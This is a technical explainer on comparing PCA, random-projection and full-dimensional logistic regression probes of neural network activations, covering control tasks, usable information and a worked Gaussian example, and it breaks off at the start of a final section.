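# Comparing PCA, random-projection and full-dimensional logistic readers of neural network activations

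## What a reader is, and why several are compared on the same activations

A neural network computes long lists of numbers as it turns an input into an output. An activation is the list computed at one layer and one position for one input, and its length, D, ranges from hundreds to many thousands. A reader is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to predict a label, such as whether a word is a noun or whether a photograph shows a lion. Most papers call it a probe, while neuroscientists, who train similar classifiers on brain recordings, prefer "decoder" or "readout". If a reader predicts the label well on inputs it wasn't trained on, the activations contain information about the label in a form that this reader can use.

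A reader's score depends on both the activations and the classifier, so one score doesn't show how much each contributed. Researchers therefore fit several readers to the same activations and compare their scores to learn whether the information is absent, present but hard to read, or easy to read. A typical set has a logistic regression on all D dimensions (the full-dimensional reader), another on the k directions along which the activations vary most (the PCA-k reader), and another on k random mixtures of the dimensions (the random-k reader). Such a set, fitted to the same examples and labels, is a reader ladder. Its rungs differ in capacity, meaning how rich a set of functions training can choose from. The practice has no settled name ("rank sweep", "probe-capacity sweep" and "rank-matched readout" all occur) and no agreed founding paper, although the methods it combines are old.

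### Logistic regression on frozen activations

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method in language research, distinguishes the dataset on which the network learned its original task from a second dataset, which pairs inputs with the property of interest and is used to train only the reader. The researcher runs each input from the second dataset through the network, stores the activation $x_i$ at the chosen layer, and pairs it with the label $y_i$. The network's weights stay frozen while the reader learns. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, likened such readers to thermometers placed at many points in a network, and made sure that training them could not alter it. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, their linear readers' validation error fell almost steadily with depth, from 0.99 on the raw input to 0.31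 at the last block they measured.

For a yes-or-no label, logistic regression computes a weighted sum of the activation's dimensions and squashes it into a probability:

$$p(y=1\mid x)=\sigma(w\cdot x+b),\qquad \sigma(a)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a}}.$$

Training picks the weight vector $w$ and the offset $b$ that minimise

$$-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[y_i\log p_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\Big]+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2 ,$$

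where $p_i$ is the probability that the reader gives to $y=1$ for example $i$. The sum is the log loss, which grows when the reader puts low probability on the right answer. The last term is the weight penalty, and the researcher sets its strength $\lambda$. A direction along which activations barely vary needs a large weight before it can move the prediction, so the penalty falls hardest on signals of that sort. With more than two classes, a matrix $W$ replaces $w$ and the softmax function replaces $\sigma$. Either way the problem is convex, as Alain and Bengio point out, and training cannot get stuck in a local minimum. That matters for comparisons, because a low score then has one excuse fewer.

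A reader's accuracy counts only on held-out examples, because a flat boundary in D dimensions can separate any labelling of D + 1 points in general position. A full-dimensional reader with few training examples can therefore score perfectly on them without having learned anything. It matters just as much which examples are held out. *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* (Kriegeskorte and Douglas, 2018) gives the example of a decoder that tells one photograph of a cat from one photograph of a dog. If it succeeds on new recordings of responses to the same two photographs, the recordings carry some information about the images, which would be true even in the retina. To claim that the recordings separate cats from dogs, the experimenter has to test the decoder on cats and dogs that were not in its training set.

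### Two ways to discard dimensions

The lower rungs of the ladder put one step in front of the same logistic regression. Principal component analysis (PCA) takes the mean $\mu$ of the training activations and their covariance matrix

$$C=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (x_i-\mu)(x_i-\mu)^\top .$$

The eigenvectors of $C$ are perpendicular directions, and the eigenvalue of each equals the variance of the activations along it. The researcher keeps the k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, makes them the columns of a matrix $U_k$, and gives the reader $z=U_k^\top(x-\mu)$ instead of $x$. For a random Gaussian projection, the researcher doesn't analyze the activations, but fills a k-by-D matrix $R$ with independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $1/k$, and gives the reader $z=Rx$. The variance of $1/k$ preserves squared lengths on average.

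PCA chooses its k directions using the activations but not the labels, while a random projection uses neither. Using the labels to help choose the directions gives a supervised subspace, which is a different method and usually produces a more accurate reader at the same k.

All of these readers are linear in the original activation. For PCA,

$$w\cdot U_k^\top(x-\mu)+b=(U_kw)\cdot x+b',$$

so a PCA-k reader is a full-dimensional reader whose weight vector has to lie in the span of k chosen directions. The random-k reader obeys the same rule with $R^\top w$ in place of $U_kw$. It follows that the full-dimensional reader could always copy a lower rung exactly. Where a lower rung nonetheless scores better on held-out examples, the cause lies in estimating thousands of weights from limited data (overfitting), and not in anything the full-dimensional reader is unable to express.

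Earlier studies have used methods similar to the ladder. Alain and Bengio describe 2011 work by Montavon and colleagues that ran a nonlinear variant of PCA on each layer of an image network, fitted a linear classifier to the leading d components, and varied d. Deeper layers did well with fewer components. Alain and Bengio reduced dimensions to save memory. Early layers of the Inception v3 network have a few million features, so a single reader on them takes gigabytes, and one of their solutions was to keep a fixed random subset of the features. In neuroscience, *Emergence of transformation-tolerant representations of visual objects in rat lateral extrastriate cortex* reports linear classifiers on random groups of 6, 12, 24, 48 and 96 neurons from each of four visual areas, so that an area has no advantage from having more recorded neurons.

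### Why one reader is not enough

When a reader fails, it may be too weak to find a property that the network does represent. Researchers have often concluded instead that the network does not represent the property, and Belinkov collects several such statements. A reader that uses only a weighted sum, for example, can be too weak. Suppose two coordinates of an activation are each +1 or −1 by independent coin flips, and the label is "yes" when they agree. The activation determines the label, yet no weighted sum of the two coordinates predicts it better than chance.

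A powerful reader can succeed even when the activations don't represent the property it reads. A deep classifier trained on raw pixels can learn to recognise lions, but nobody would infer that the camera represents lions. Hewitt and Liang (2019) argue in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if the activations preserve the input, a sufficiently expressive reader with enough data can learn any task from them. They therefore treat a reader's result as depending on both the reader and the activations, rather than as a direct measurement of the activations.

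Even a middling score is hard to interpret alone. Belinkov gives the example of an accuracy of 87.8. It can be compared with the accuracy of always guessing the most common class, or with the same reader's accuracy on a network with random weights, which can be surprisingly high. When Alain and Bengio fitted linear readers to a small digit-recognising network before training it, the readers' error fell from 8% at the input to 2% at a higher layer, through random features alone.

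Neuroscientists have a reason to favour linear readers even though they are weak. A neuron roughly computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a threshold, as a linear classifier does. If a linear decoder can extract information from a population's activity, a single downstream neuron with enough connections to that population could in principle extract it in one step. Kriegeskorte and Douglas report that the field calls such information "explicit". The retina has all the information about a picture that later areas receive, but its activity patterns for cats and dogs are so entangled that a linear decoder should fail to tell new cats from new dogs.

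The argument carries over fairly well to artificial networks. Their units also start from weighted sums, and the usual image classifier ends in a linear layer, so Alain and Bengio regard a linear classifier as the simplest useful consumer of a representation. But showing that a downstream unit could read some information doesn't show that it does, and Kriegeskorte and Douglas stress that decoding reveals the products of a computation but leaves the process open. A downstream unit can also put weight on any of the D dimensions and isn't restricted to the leading principal components, so the argument from explicitness supports the full-dimensional reader and gives no special support to the PCA-k reader.

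The weights of a successful reader also don't reliably show where the signal is. Kriegeskorte and Douglas give an example with two measurement channels that share noise, only one of which responds to the stimulus. The best linear decoder gives the unresponsive channel a sizeable negative weight, because subtracting it cancels the noise in the other.

### Shuffled labels and control tasks

The simplest control is to shuffle the labels across examples and fit the reader again. Shuffling breaks the link between activations and labels, so accuracy on held-out examples should drop to chance. If it doesn't, information has leaked between the sets or the code has a bug. Repeating the shuffle many times also shows how much chance scores vary on a test set of that size. With shuffled labels, only the training score shows how well each reader can memorise, since a memorised random label doesn't help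 with a new example.

Hewitt and Liang wanted a control in which memorising improves accuracy on the test set. They worked with part-of-speech tagging, where the reader receives the activation of one word in a sentence and predicts which of 45 grammatical categories the word belongs to. In their control task, every word in the vocabulary gets a random tag, drawn with the same frequencies as the real tags, and keeps it in every sentence. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, but a reader that identifies the word and has memorised its tag will get it right on new sentences. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. The representations came from the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model.

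| Reader (Hewitt and Liang) | Real tags, % | Control tags, % | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, default settings | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, far fewer units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

On real tags, all four readers have nearly the same accuracy. On arbitrary tags, the large nonlinear reader is more than twenty points ahead of the default linear one, so its extra tenth of a point on real tags is weak evidence of anything nonlinear in ELMo. The rank-10 reader is the closest of the four to a reader given reduced-dimensional activations. It can use only ten directions, which training picks with the help of the labels, and it loses 0.2 points of accuracy on real tags and 7.2 on arbitrary ones. Dropout, the usual way to restrain these readers, hardly helped the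 nonlinear ones.

Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. A linear reader tags slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2 against 96.6), but it is more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that the reader uses it to predict the tag.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) objects to this method because a lookup table solves the control task as well as anything can, so maximising selectivity means choosing readers that are bad at memorising. It adds that knowing a language is partly memory, and that it is unclear why a reader should be penalised for memorising. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that elicits the label by prompting the language model reached 74.48% on the control task.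 This gave it the worst selectivity of the probes compared, although other tests in the same paper pointed the opposite way. The paper attributes this low selectivity to the measure's assumption that random labels cannot be in the representation. The assumption fails because the representation contains word identity, and the control label is a function of word identity.

Researchers still use this control. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), for example, builds one for part-of-speech data by giving each distinct word a random tag. The control is better for measuring the reader on a given set of activations than for judging the network. It also needs units that recur across the training and test sets, as words do, and Belinkov finds it unclear how to extend it to properties of whole sentences. For many ladders, then, shuffled labels are the only one of the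 two controls available.

*Pareto Probing* (2020) uses a whole family of readers instead of choosing one. It plots their accuracy against their complexity and compares representations by the frontier, the set of readers that no other reader beats on both accuracy and simplicity. A reader ladder is a small version of that plot that takes less compute.

### "Present" and "easily readable", in bits

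Information theory supplies a definition of "present". The entropy $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty in the label, one bit for a balanced yes-or-no question, and the mutual information

$$I(X;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid X)$$

is the part of it that the activation removes for someone who can compute anything. A label is present when $I(X;Y)>0$, which is to say when some function of the activation, however complicated, achieves a lower expected log loss than always quoting the base rate. (Accuracy is a blunter test. With a rare label, an activation can be informative without ever making "yes" the better guess.)

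Pimentel and colleagues took mutual information to be what probing measures, and two conclusions followed. Any reader $q$ with expected log loss $H_q(Y\mid X)$ gives a lower bound,

$$I(X;Y)\ \ge\ H(Y)-H_q(Y\mid X),$$

and a better reader gives a tighter one, so researchers should always use the best reader they can train and stop worrying about its complexity. The other conclusion is more damaging. A network layer computes its activations from the input, and computation cannot add mutual information. If no two sentences share the same activations, none gets lost either, so the activations contain exactly as much about grammar as the sentence itself, and the answer was available before anyone fitted a reader.

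Both steps are sound, but Pimentel and colleagues' own measurements show that the steps settle little in practice. They compared BERT, a language model that builds its word vectors from context, with fastText, which gives every word one fixed vector. In theory, BERT cannot contain less information about parts of speech than fastText. Yet the estimate was lower for BERT in six of eleven languages, by 4.2% of the total uncertainty in Turkish, because the readers could not extract all the information present. They ended by calling for a rigorous account of how easy information is to extract.

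Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, provide one. They begin with a predictive family $\mathcal V$, the set of functions that the observer may use. Each member $f$ takes an activation $x$, or a blank $\varnothing$ when there is no activation to look at, and returns a probability distribution over labels. One condition applies: whatever distribution a member can return, the family must also have a member that returns it regardless of the input, so that ignoring the activation is always an option. Then

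$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\big[-\log f[x](y)\big],\qquad H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\big[-\log f[\varnothing](y)\big],$$

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X).$$

Predictive V-information, $I_{\mathcal V}$, is the drop in the best achievable log loss when the observer gets to see the activation. A label is "easily readable" only relative to a named low-capacity family, and the phrase means that $I_{\mathcal V}$ for that family makes up most of the label's entropy.

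Mutual information is the special case in which every function is allowed. For any $f$, the expected log loss splits into two parts,

$$\mathbb E\big[-\log f[x](y)\big]=H(Y\mid X)+\mathbb E_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x)\,\Vert\,f[x]\big),$$

and the second part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the reader's, is never negative. It vanishes when $f[x]$ is the true conditional distribution. The family of all functions includes that one, so the infimum is $H(Y\mid X)$. The same step with a blank input gives $H(Y)$, and the difference is $I(X;Y)$.

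The definition also explains how a layer can make information more usable without creating any. Let $t$ be some processing step. Applying a function $g$ to $t(x)$ gives the same result as applying the combined function "apply $t$, then $g$" to $x$. If every function is allowed, the combined one is too, so processing gains nothing. But a small family may not include the combined function, and then processing can help. In the coin-flip example, logistic regression gets zero bits from the two coordinates, but it gets the full bit if $t$ multiplies them together. Xu and colleagues give decryption as another example. An encrypted message and its plain text carry the same mutual information about any topic, but a reader with limited computation can use only the plain text.

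PCA and random projection are linear, so either one followed by logistic regression is still a logistic regression on the original activations. Neither projection can therefore raise the V-information of the logistic family, provided that no penalty restricts the weights. Define the gap as the full-dimensional reader's score minus the score of a PCA or random-projection reader, where the score is log loss with its sign reversed. With unlimited data, this gap would be zero or positive. A negative gap in a real experiment results from the finite sample.

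How well can a finite sample pin the quantity down? Xu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-2\delta$, an estimate from $N$ examples misses the true value by no more than

$$4\,\mathfrak R_N+2B\sqrt{\frac{2\log(1/\delta)}{N}},$$

where $B$ bounds the log-probabilities and the Rademacher complexity $\mathfrak R_N$ measures how well the family can fit random noise on $N$ examples. Richer families have a larger $\mathfrak R_N$, so the readers that can find the most information also come with the loosest guarantee.

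In practice, one fits the reader on training data and subtracts its held-out log loss from that of the base rate. *Data Checklist* (Zhang, Behzad and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to datasets rather than activations. In a collection of tweets labelled for hate speech, the full text gave the chosen model family 0.649 bits about the label, and a hand-picked list of offensive words alone gave it 0.563 bits.

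### What a representation adds to a baseline

To measure what a representation offers beyond something simpler, such as word identity, researchers usually score a reader on each and subtract the simpler one's score. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) shows how this can mislead. If activations encode part of speech only for words whose identity leaves it ambiguous, they score below word identity, because such words are fairly rare. The difference is then negative, even though the activations hold exactly the information about part of speech that word identity lacks.

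Their remedy is to give the reader the baseline $B$ in both runs. One reader gets $B$ and the representation side by side; the other gets $B$ next to a block of zeros. The difference in log loss estimates the conditional V-information

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y\mid B)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid B)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid B,X).$$

With ELMo's non-contextual word vectors as the baseline, simple subtraction gave 0.20 bits of information about coarse part of speech for the first layer and 0.16 for the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. Much of the second layer's apparent deficit therefore came from the loss of word identity, as Hewitt and Liang had suspected. In RoBERTa, a newer and deeper model, part-of-speech information that the input vectors lacked persisted into much later layers than subtraction had indicated. For named entities and sentiment, the change of method made no difference.

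The k projected numbers in a PCA-k or random-k reader are linear functions of the activation, so adding them to the full activation adds no information that logistic regression can use. If the readers are fitted without a penalty, the gap in log loss between the full-dimensional reader and either of these readers is therefore the conditional V-information of the activation given those k numbers. This doesn't hold between PCA-k and random-k, because neither set of directions contains the other. Equal scores may come from different parts of the signal, and a third reader trained on both sets together can test whether they do.

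### A fair comparison

A performance gap between readers can be attributed to the directions available to them only if nothing else about the readers differs. Every reader should get the same examples, labels and split into training, validation and held-out sets. If several activations come from one document or photograph, they should all go in the same set.

The researcher should compute the principal components, and any centring or rescaling, from the training set alone, fit the reader on the transformed training examples, and then apply both the transformation and the reader, unchanged, to the remaining examples. Moscovich and Rosset (2019), in *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing*, show that preprocessing all the data first can bias the validation error considerably, in either direction, even when the preprocessing uses no labels, as in PCA. They found that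 seven of 20 articles in *Science* that used cross-validated prediction had preprocessed the full dataset first, one of them with PCA.

A random-k reader's performance depends on which matrix $R$ is drawn, so one draw is not enough to judge it. The researcher should repeat the reader with perhaps twenty independent matrices and report the average and the spread. Keeping only the best draw would use the labels to select a subspace that was meant to be chosen without them.

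The penalty strength $\lambda$ needs to be tuned separately for each reader on validation data, because the same value can constrain different readers by different amounts. Since the columns of $U_k$ are perpendicular and have unit length, $\lVert U_kw\rVert=\lVert w\rVert$, so a PCA-k reader and the full-dimensional reader receive the same penalty for the same boundary. For a random projection, $\lVert R^\top w\rVert^2$ averages $(D/k)\lVert w\rVert^2$. With D = 4,096 and k = 64, the random-k reader's weight vector in the original space is therefore about eight times as long for the same penalty. Rescaling each principal component to unit variance, which some software does on request, also changes the penalty for a given boundary.

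Testing the readers on the same examples can also reduce the uncertainty in the gap between their scores. Suppose the full-dimensional reader gets 910 of 1,000 held-out examples right and the PCA-k reader gets 890. If the two scores are treated as independent, the 2-point difference has a standard error of about 1.3 points, which is too large to show that one reader is better. But if the readers disagree on only 40 examples, with the full-dimensional reader right on 30 and the PCA-k reader right on 10, the standard error of the paired difference is about 0.6 points and the gap is hard to attribute to chance. A bootstrap that resamples examples and rescores both readers each time can estimate this uncertainty for any metric. If the 1,000 examples come from only 50 documents, the bootstrap needs to resample whole documents.

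## A constructed example: one signal placed in three directions

It is hard to check what a gap between two readers means on real activations, because nobody knows in advance where the information about a label lies. This example uses artificial data, where its location is known. Suppose that activations have D = 1,024 dimensions and are split evenly between two classes. Each class is Gaussian with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and the class means differ by a vector $\delta$ along one direction, the signal direction. The 1,023 directions perpendicular to it each have variance 1 and carry no information about the class.

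The three cases below differ only in the scale of the activations along the signal direction. The standard deviation within each class along that direction is 10 in case A, 1 in case B and 0.1 in case C. The class means are always four of those standard deviations apart. The readers use exact population means and covariances, as if they had unlimited training data, and at first there is no weight penalty. The PCA and random readers use k = 64.

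| Case | Standard deviation along the signal | Difference in means | Full-dimensional | PCA-64 | Random-64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 40 | 97.7% | 97.7% | 96.9% |
| B | 1 | 4 | 97.7% | 97.7% | 69.1% |
| C | 0.1 | 0.4 | 97.7% | 50.0% | 52.1% |

Every row contains the same amount of information about the class, and a full-dimensional logistic regression recovers it equally well in each. The PCA and random-projection readers, however, range from almost perfect agreement with the full-dimensional reader to chance.

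### The best accuracy a linear reader can reach

A linear reader with weights $w$ turns each activation into the single number $w\cdot x$. Within a class, that number is Gaussian with variance $w^\top\Sigma w$, and the two class means lie $w\cdot\delta$ apart. If the reader puts its threshold halfway between them, its accuracy is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\delta}{2\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}}\right),$$

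where $\Phi(a)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $a$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how large the fraction can get:

$$(w\cdot\delta)^2=\big(\Sigma^{1/2}w\cdot\Sigma^{-1/2}\delta\big)^2\le (w^\top\Sigma w)(\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta).$$

The two sides are equal when $w$ is a multiple of $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, so the best linear accuracy is

$$\Phi(\Delta/2),\qquad \Delta^2=\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta .$$

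$\Delta$ is the distance between the class means in units of within-class standard deviation. In the three directions it is 40/10, 4/1 and 0.4/0.1, all equal to 4, so $\Phi(\Delta/2) = \Phi(2)$ = 97.7%.

Logistic regression reaches this optimum. For two equally common Gaussian classes with a shared covariance, the log-odds of the second class are $\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\bar\mu)$, where $\bar\mu$ is the midpoint between the means. These log-odds are linear in $x$, so logistic regression can represent them exactly, and no nonlinear reader could do better.

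### Why PCA keeps the signal in two cases and drops it in the third

PCA ranks directions by total variance, which includes the spread between the classes as well as the spread within them. If the within-class standard deviation along the signal is $s$ and the means are $m$ apart, each mean lies $m/2$ from the overall mean, and the total variance is

$$s^2+\frac{m^2}{4}=s^2+\frac{(4s)^2}{4}=5s^2 .$$

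This gives 500 in case A, 5 in case B and 0.05 in case C, against 1 for every other direction.

In cases A and B, the signal direction is therefore the first principal component, and PCA-1 would do as well as PCA-64. In case B, the signal direction has the same variance within a class as any other direction, but the separation between the classes contributes 4 of its 5 units of total variance, so PCA finds it without using labels.

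In case C, all 1,023 noise directions rank above the signal. PCA-64 keeps 64 of them, and since none is related to the class, it scores 50%, which is chance. PCA-1023 also scores 50%, and adding the last component raises the score to 97.7%. The score also changes abruptly with the signal's scale, $s$. The signal ranks first if $5s^2$ is above 1 and last if it is below 1, so PCA-64 goes from perfect agreement with the full reader to chance as $s$ falls past 0.447. Components estimated from a finite sample would be slightly tilted, which would make this change more gradual.

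### What a random projection keeps

A random-64 reader can use any direction in the 64-dimensional subspace $S$ spanned by the rows of $R$. Let $e$ be the signal direction, and let $\rho$ be the squared length of the part of $e$ that lies inside $S$. Because $S$ is equally likely to have any orientation, $\rho$ averages k/D = 64/1,024 = 1/16.

Let $u$ be the unit vector in $S$ closest to $e$. It mixes the signal with some noise direction $v$:

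$$u=\sqrt{\rho}\,e+\sqrt{1-\rho}\,v .$$

The 63 directions in $S$ perpendicular to $u$ are also perpendicular to $e$, so the classes do not differ along them. Their noise is uncorrelated with the noise along $u$ too, so they cannot help to cancel it, and the best reader puts all its weight on $u$. Along $u$, the class means are $\sqrt\rho\,m$ apart and the within-class variance is $\rho s^2+(1-\rho)$. Hence

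$$\Delta_R^2=\frac{\rho m^2}{\rho s^2+1-\rho}.$$

With $\rho$ at its average of 1/16, the numbers are:

- In case A, $\Delta_R^2$ = 100/(6.25 + 0.9375) = 13.91, so $\Delta_R$ = 3.73 and the accuracy is $\Phi(1.865)$ = 96.9%.
- In case B, $\Delta_R^2$ = 1/(0.0625 + 0.9375) = 1, so the accuracy is $\Phi(0.5)$ = 69.1%.
- In case C, $\Delta_R^2$ = 0.01/(0.000625 + 0.9375) = 0.0107, so $\Delta_R$ = 0.103 and the accuracy is $\Phi(0.052)$ = 52.1%.

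A published formula confirms case B. *Asymptotic Analysis of an Ensemble of Randomly Projected Linear Discriminants* (Niyazi, Kammoun and colleagues, 2020) studies linear discriminant analysis, a classifier built on the same Gaussian model. When $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix, the paper gives the error after one random projection from p to d dimensions as $\Phi\big(-\tfrac12\lVert\delta\rVert\sqrt{d/p}\big)$. For p = 1,024, d = 64 and $\lVert\delta\rVert$ = 4, the error is 30.9%.

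The value of $\rho$ varies from one random matrix to the next, with a standard deviation of about 0.011. This variation moves the accuracy by about 1.5 points either way in case B, but by only 0.2 points in case A.

Unlike PCA, a random projection improves gradually as k grows:

| k | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 96.9% | 69.1% | 52.1% |
| 256 | 97.6% | 84.1% | 54.6% |
| 512 | 97.7% | 92.1% | 57.9% |
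| 960 | 97.7% | 97.4% | 76.5% |

In case C, even when the random projection keeps half of the dimensions, the reader scores only eight points above chance. Any projected direction that includes some of the signal also includes noise from the 1,023 directions whose standard deviation is ten times larger.

One can average over several random matrices in two ways. Averaging the accuracies of twenty random-64 readers gives about 69% in case B. Averaging the twenty readers' outputs on each example and classifying by the result would give about 93%, because the readers' weight vectors share the same signal component but have independent noise components, which shrink in the average. Niyazi and colleagues prove that, for an identity covariance and known class statistics, an infinite ensemble performs as well as the full-dimensional classifier. But twenty random 64-dimensional subspaces together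 span all 1,024 dimensions, so the ensemble is no longer a low-dimensional reader. Only the average of the separate accuracies measures how well a reader does with 64 random dimensions.

### Nested readers

The accuracy formula shows why neither projected reader beats the full-dimensional one in any of the three cases. $\Delta^2$ is the maximum of $(w\cdot\delta)^2/(w^\top\Sigma w)$ over all $w$, and a projection restricts $w$ to one subspace, which cannot increase the maximum.

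The PCA readers are also nested, because PCA-65 keeps all the directions of PCA-64 and adds one, so their scores here can only stay level or rise as k increases. No such order holds between PCA-64 and random-64, since PCA-64 is 29 points ahead in case B and two points behind in case C.

Lartigue and Mukherjee (2022), in *On unsupervised projections and second order signals*, point out that if a projection does not retain the signal, no later estimator can recover it. A deep neural network trained on the 64 components that PCA keeps in case C would score 50%, just like logistic regression. A low PCA-64 score can therefore result from the choice of directions rather than the simplicity of the reader.

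### Scale, and what a weight penalty does to it

Multiplying the signal coordinate by 100 turns case C into case A. The standard deviation goes from 0.1 to 10 and the difference in means from 0.4 to 40. The operation is invertible, so it doesn't change the information in the data. But it raises PCA-64's accuracy from 50% to 97.7%, because PCA depends on the units used for each direction.

An unpenalised full-dimensional reader doesn't depend on them. For any invertible matrix $A$, replacing $x$ by $Ax$ changes the mean difference to $A\delta$ and the covariance to $A\Sigma A^\top$, and

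$$(A\delta)^\top(A\Sigma A^\top)^{-1}(A\delta)=\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta .$$

The reader compensates by changing its weight on the signal coordinate. The optimal weight is $m/s^2$, which is 0.4 in case A, 4 in case B and 40 in case C.

A weight penalty breaks this invariance because $\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$ grows with the size of the weights. The penalty for the ideal boundary is $0.16\lambda$ in case A and $1{,}600\lambda$ in case C, which is 10,000 times as large for identical predictions. With $\lambda$ = 0.01 and unlimited data, the reader in case A barely changes, and its log loss stays at about 0.09 bits. In case C, the penalty cuts the signal weight from 40 to about 3, and the log loss rises to about 0.63 bits, compared with one bit for a reader that ignores the activation. Accuracy is still 97.7% in both cases, because shrinking the only useful weight makes the predictions less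 confident but leaves the boundary halfway between the classes.

With a finite training set, accuracy suffers as well. As $\lambda$ grows, the weight vector of a penalised logistic regression approaches a multiple of the difference between the two class averages in the training data. Take 2,000 training examples, 1,000 per class. The difference along the signal is 0.4 in case C, which contributes 0.16 to the squared length of the weight vector. Each noise coordinate also shows a small accidental difference, with variance 4/2,000, and 1,023 of them contribute about 2.05 in total. The accuracy formula then gives

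$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.16}{2\sqrt{0.16\times0.01+2.05}}\right)\approx 52\%.$$

The same calculation gives 97.0% in case B and 97.7% in case A, where the accidental differences are tiny compared with the signal of 40. Ordinary linear discriminant analysis has no penalty and doesn't change under rescaling, so its accuracy is the same in all three cases. It is about 91% for 2,000 examples, according to a formula that Niyazi and colleagues quote.

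So a heavily penalised full-dimensional reader can miss a low-variance signal, much as PCA-64 does. If both fail, the signal may still be there, and it is worth refitting the full-dimensional reader with a weaker penalty or rescaled inputs before concluding that the signal is absent.

Standardising the activations, meaning dividing each coordinate by its total standard deviation, is a common precaution. Here it makes all three cases identical, with variance 1 in every direction, so PCA has no basis for ranking directions and its 64 components are arbitrary. A typical choice of components would give 59% accuracy in all three cases, which is better than the original 50% in case C but worse than the perfect result in cases A and B. Real activations have correlated coordinates, so PCA would still find some structure after standardising. A signal spread thinly over hundreds of coordinates might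 also keep its low variance, because standardising rescales coordinates rather than arbitrary directions.

### What the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees

Researchers often justify random projections with the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. Take any n points and a tolerance $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. If

$$k\ \ge\ \frac{4\ln n}{\varepsilon^2/2-\varepsilon^3/3},$$

then with high probability a suitably scaled random projection $f$ to k dimensions satisfies

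$$(1-\varepsilon)\lVert x-y\rVert^2<\lVert f(x)-f(y)\rVert^2<(1+\varepsilon)\lVert x-y\rVert^2$$

for every pair of points at once. The original dimension D does not appear in the bound, and neither does anything about how the points are arranged.

For 2,000 points and a tolerance of 20% on squared distances, the numerator is 4 × 7.601 = 30.40 and the denominator is 0.02 − 0.00267 = 0.01733. The bound is therefore about 1,750 dimensions, more than the 1,024 that the activations already have. For a million points with a 50% tolerance, the same calculation gives 663, which matches the example in scikit-learn's documentation for *sklearn.random_projection.johnson_lindenstrauss_min_dim*.

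At k = 64, the bound gives no guarantee for 2,000 points, because even a tolerance close to 100% would require 183 dimensions. For a single pair, the squared distance after projection still typically lands within about 18% of its original value. The lemma requires more dimensions because it covers the worst of two million pairs, in any possible arrangement of the points.

Even if a projection preserved every squared distance to within 20%, that would guarantee almost nothing about the separation between classes in case C. The average squared distance is 2 × (1,023 + 0.01) = 2,046.02 between two activations from the same class and 2,046.18 between two from different classes. The class difference adds 0.16, or 0.008% of the total, while the tolerance allows errors of about 409. Shrinking the tolerance to 0.008% would raise the bound to about ten billion dimensions. In case A, the averages are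 2,246 and 3,846, and a 20% error on each would still leave a clear gap between them.

A random projection roughly preserves the distance between the two class means, which stays close to 0.4 in case C, but it increases the noise along the line between them. In the original space, the activations have a standard deviation of only 0.1 along that line. After the projection (with variance $1/k$ for the entries of $R$), the standard deviation is about 4 in every direction, because each new coordinate mixes all the old ones. The separation therefore falls from four standard deviations to about a tenth of one.

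*Experiments with Random Projection* (Dasgupta, 2013) defines a measure of separation for which such guarantees do hold. Two spherical clusters with standard deviation $\sigma$ in n dimensions are c-separated if their centres are at least $c\,\sigma\sqrt n$ apart. For clusters of other shapes, the square root of the summed variances replaces $\sigma\sqrt n$. A random projection approximately preserves c, and the number of dimensions it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of clusters. The value of c is 1.19 in case A, 0.125 in case B and 0.0125 in case C.

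In case B, where the clusters are spherical, $\Delta=c\sqrt n$. The original activations have $\Delta$ = 0.125 × 32 = 4. In 64 dimensions c is still about 0.125, but $\Delta$ falls to 0.125 × 8 = 1, the same loss computed above. Dasgupta acknowledges the limitation with a similar example, two spherical clusters that differ in a single coordinate. By his measure they are poorly separated, though it might be possible in principle to tell them apart.

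A guarantee that covers faint signals needs many more dimensions. *Random Projections for Linear Support Vector Machines* (Paul, Boutsidis and colleagues, 2013) proves such a guarantee for the support vector machine, a linear classifier that separates the classes with the widest possible margin. The projection preserves the margin, relative to the spread of the data, however small the margin was. But the number of random dimensions has to grow roughly in proportion to the rank of the data, which is the number of independent directions the data occupy. For activations that occupy all 1,024 dimensions, the guarantee therefore allows no real reduction.

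### Earlier comparisons of PCA and random projection

Researchers compared PCA and random projection on ordinary datasets long before anyone compared PCA-k and random-k readers on a neural network's activations. The better projection depended on the data, much as it does in the constructed example.

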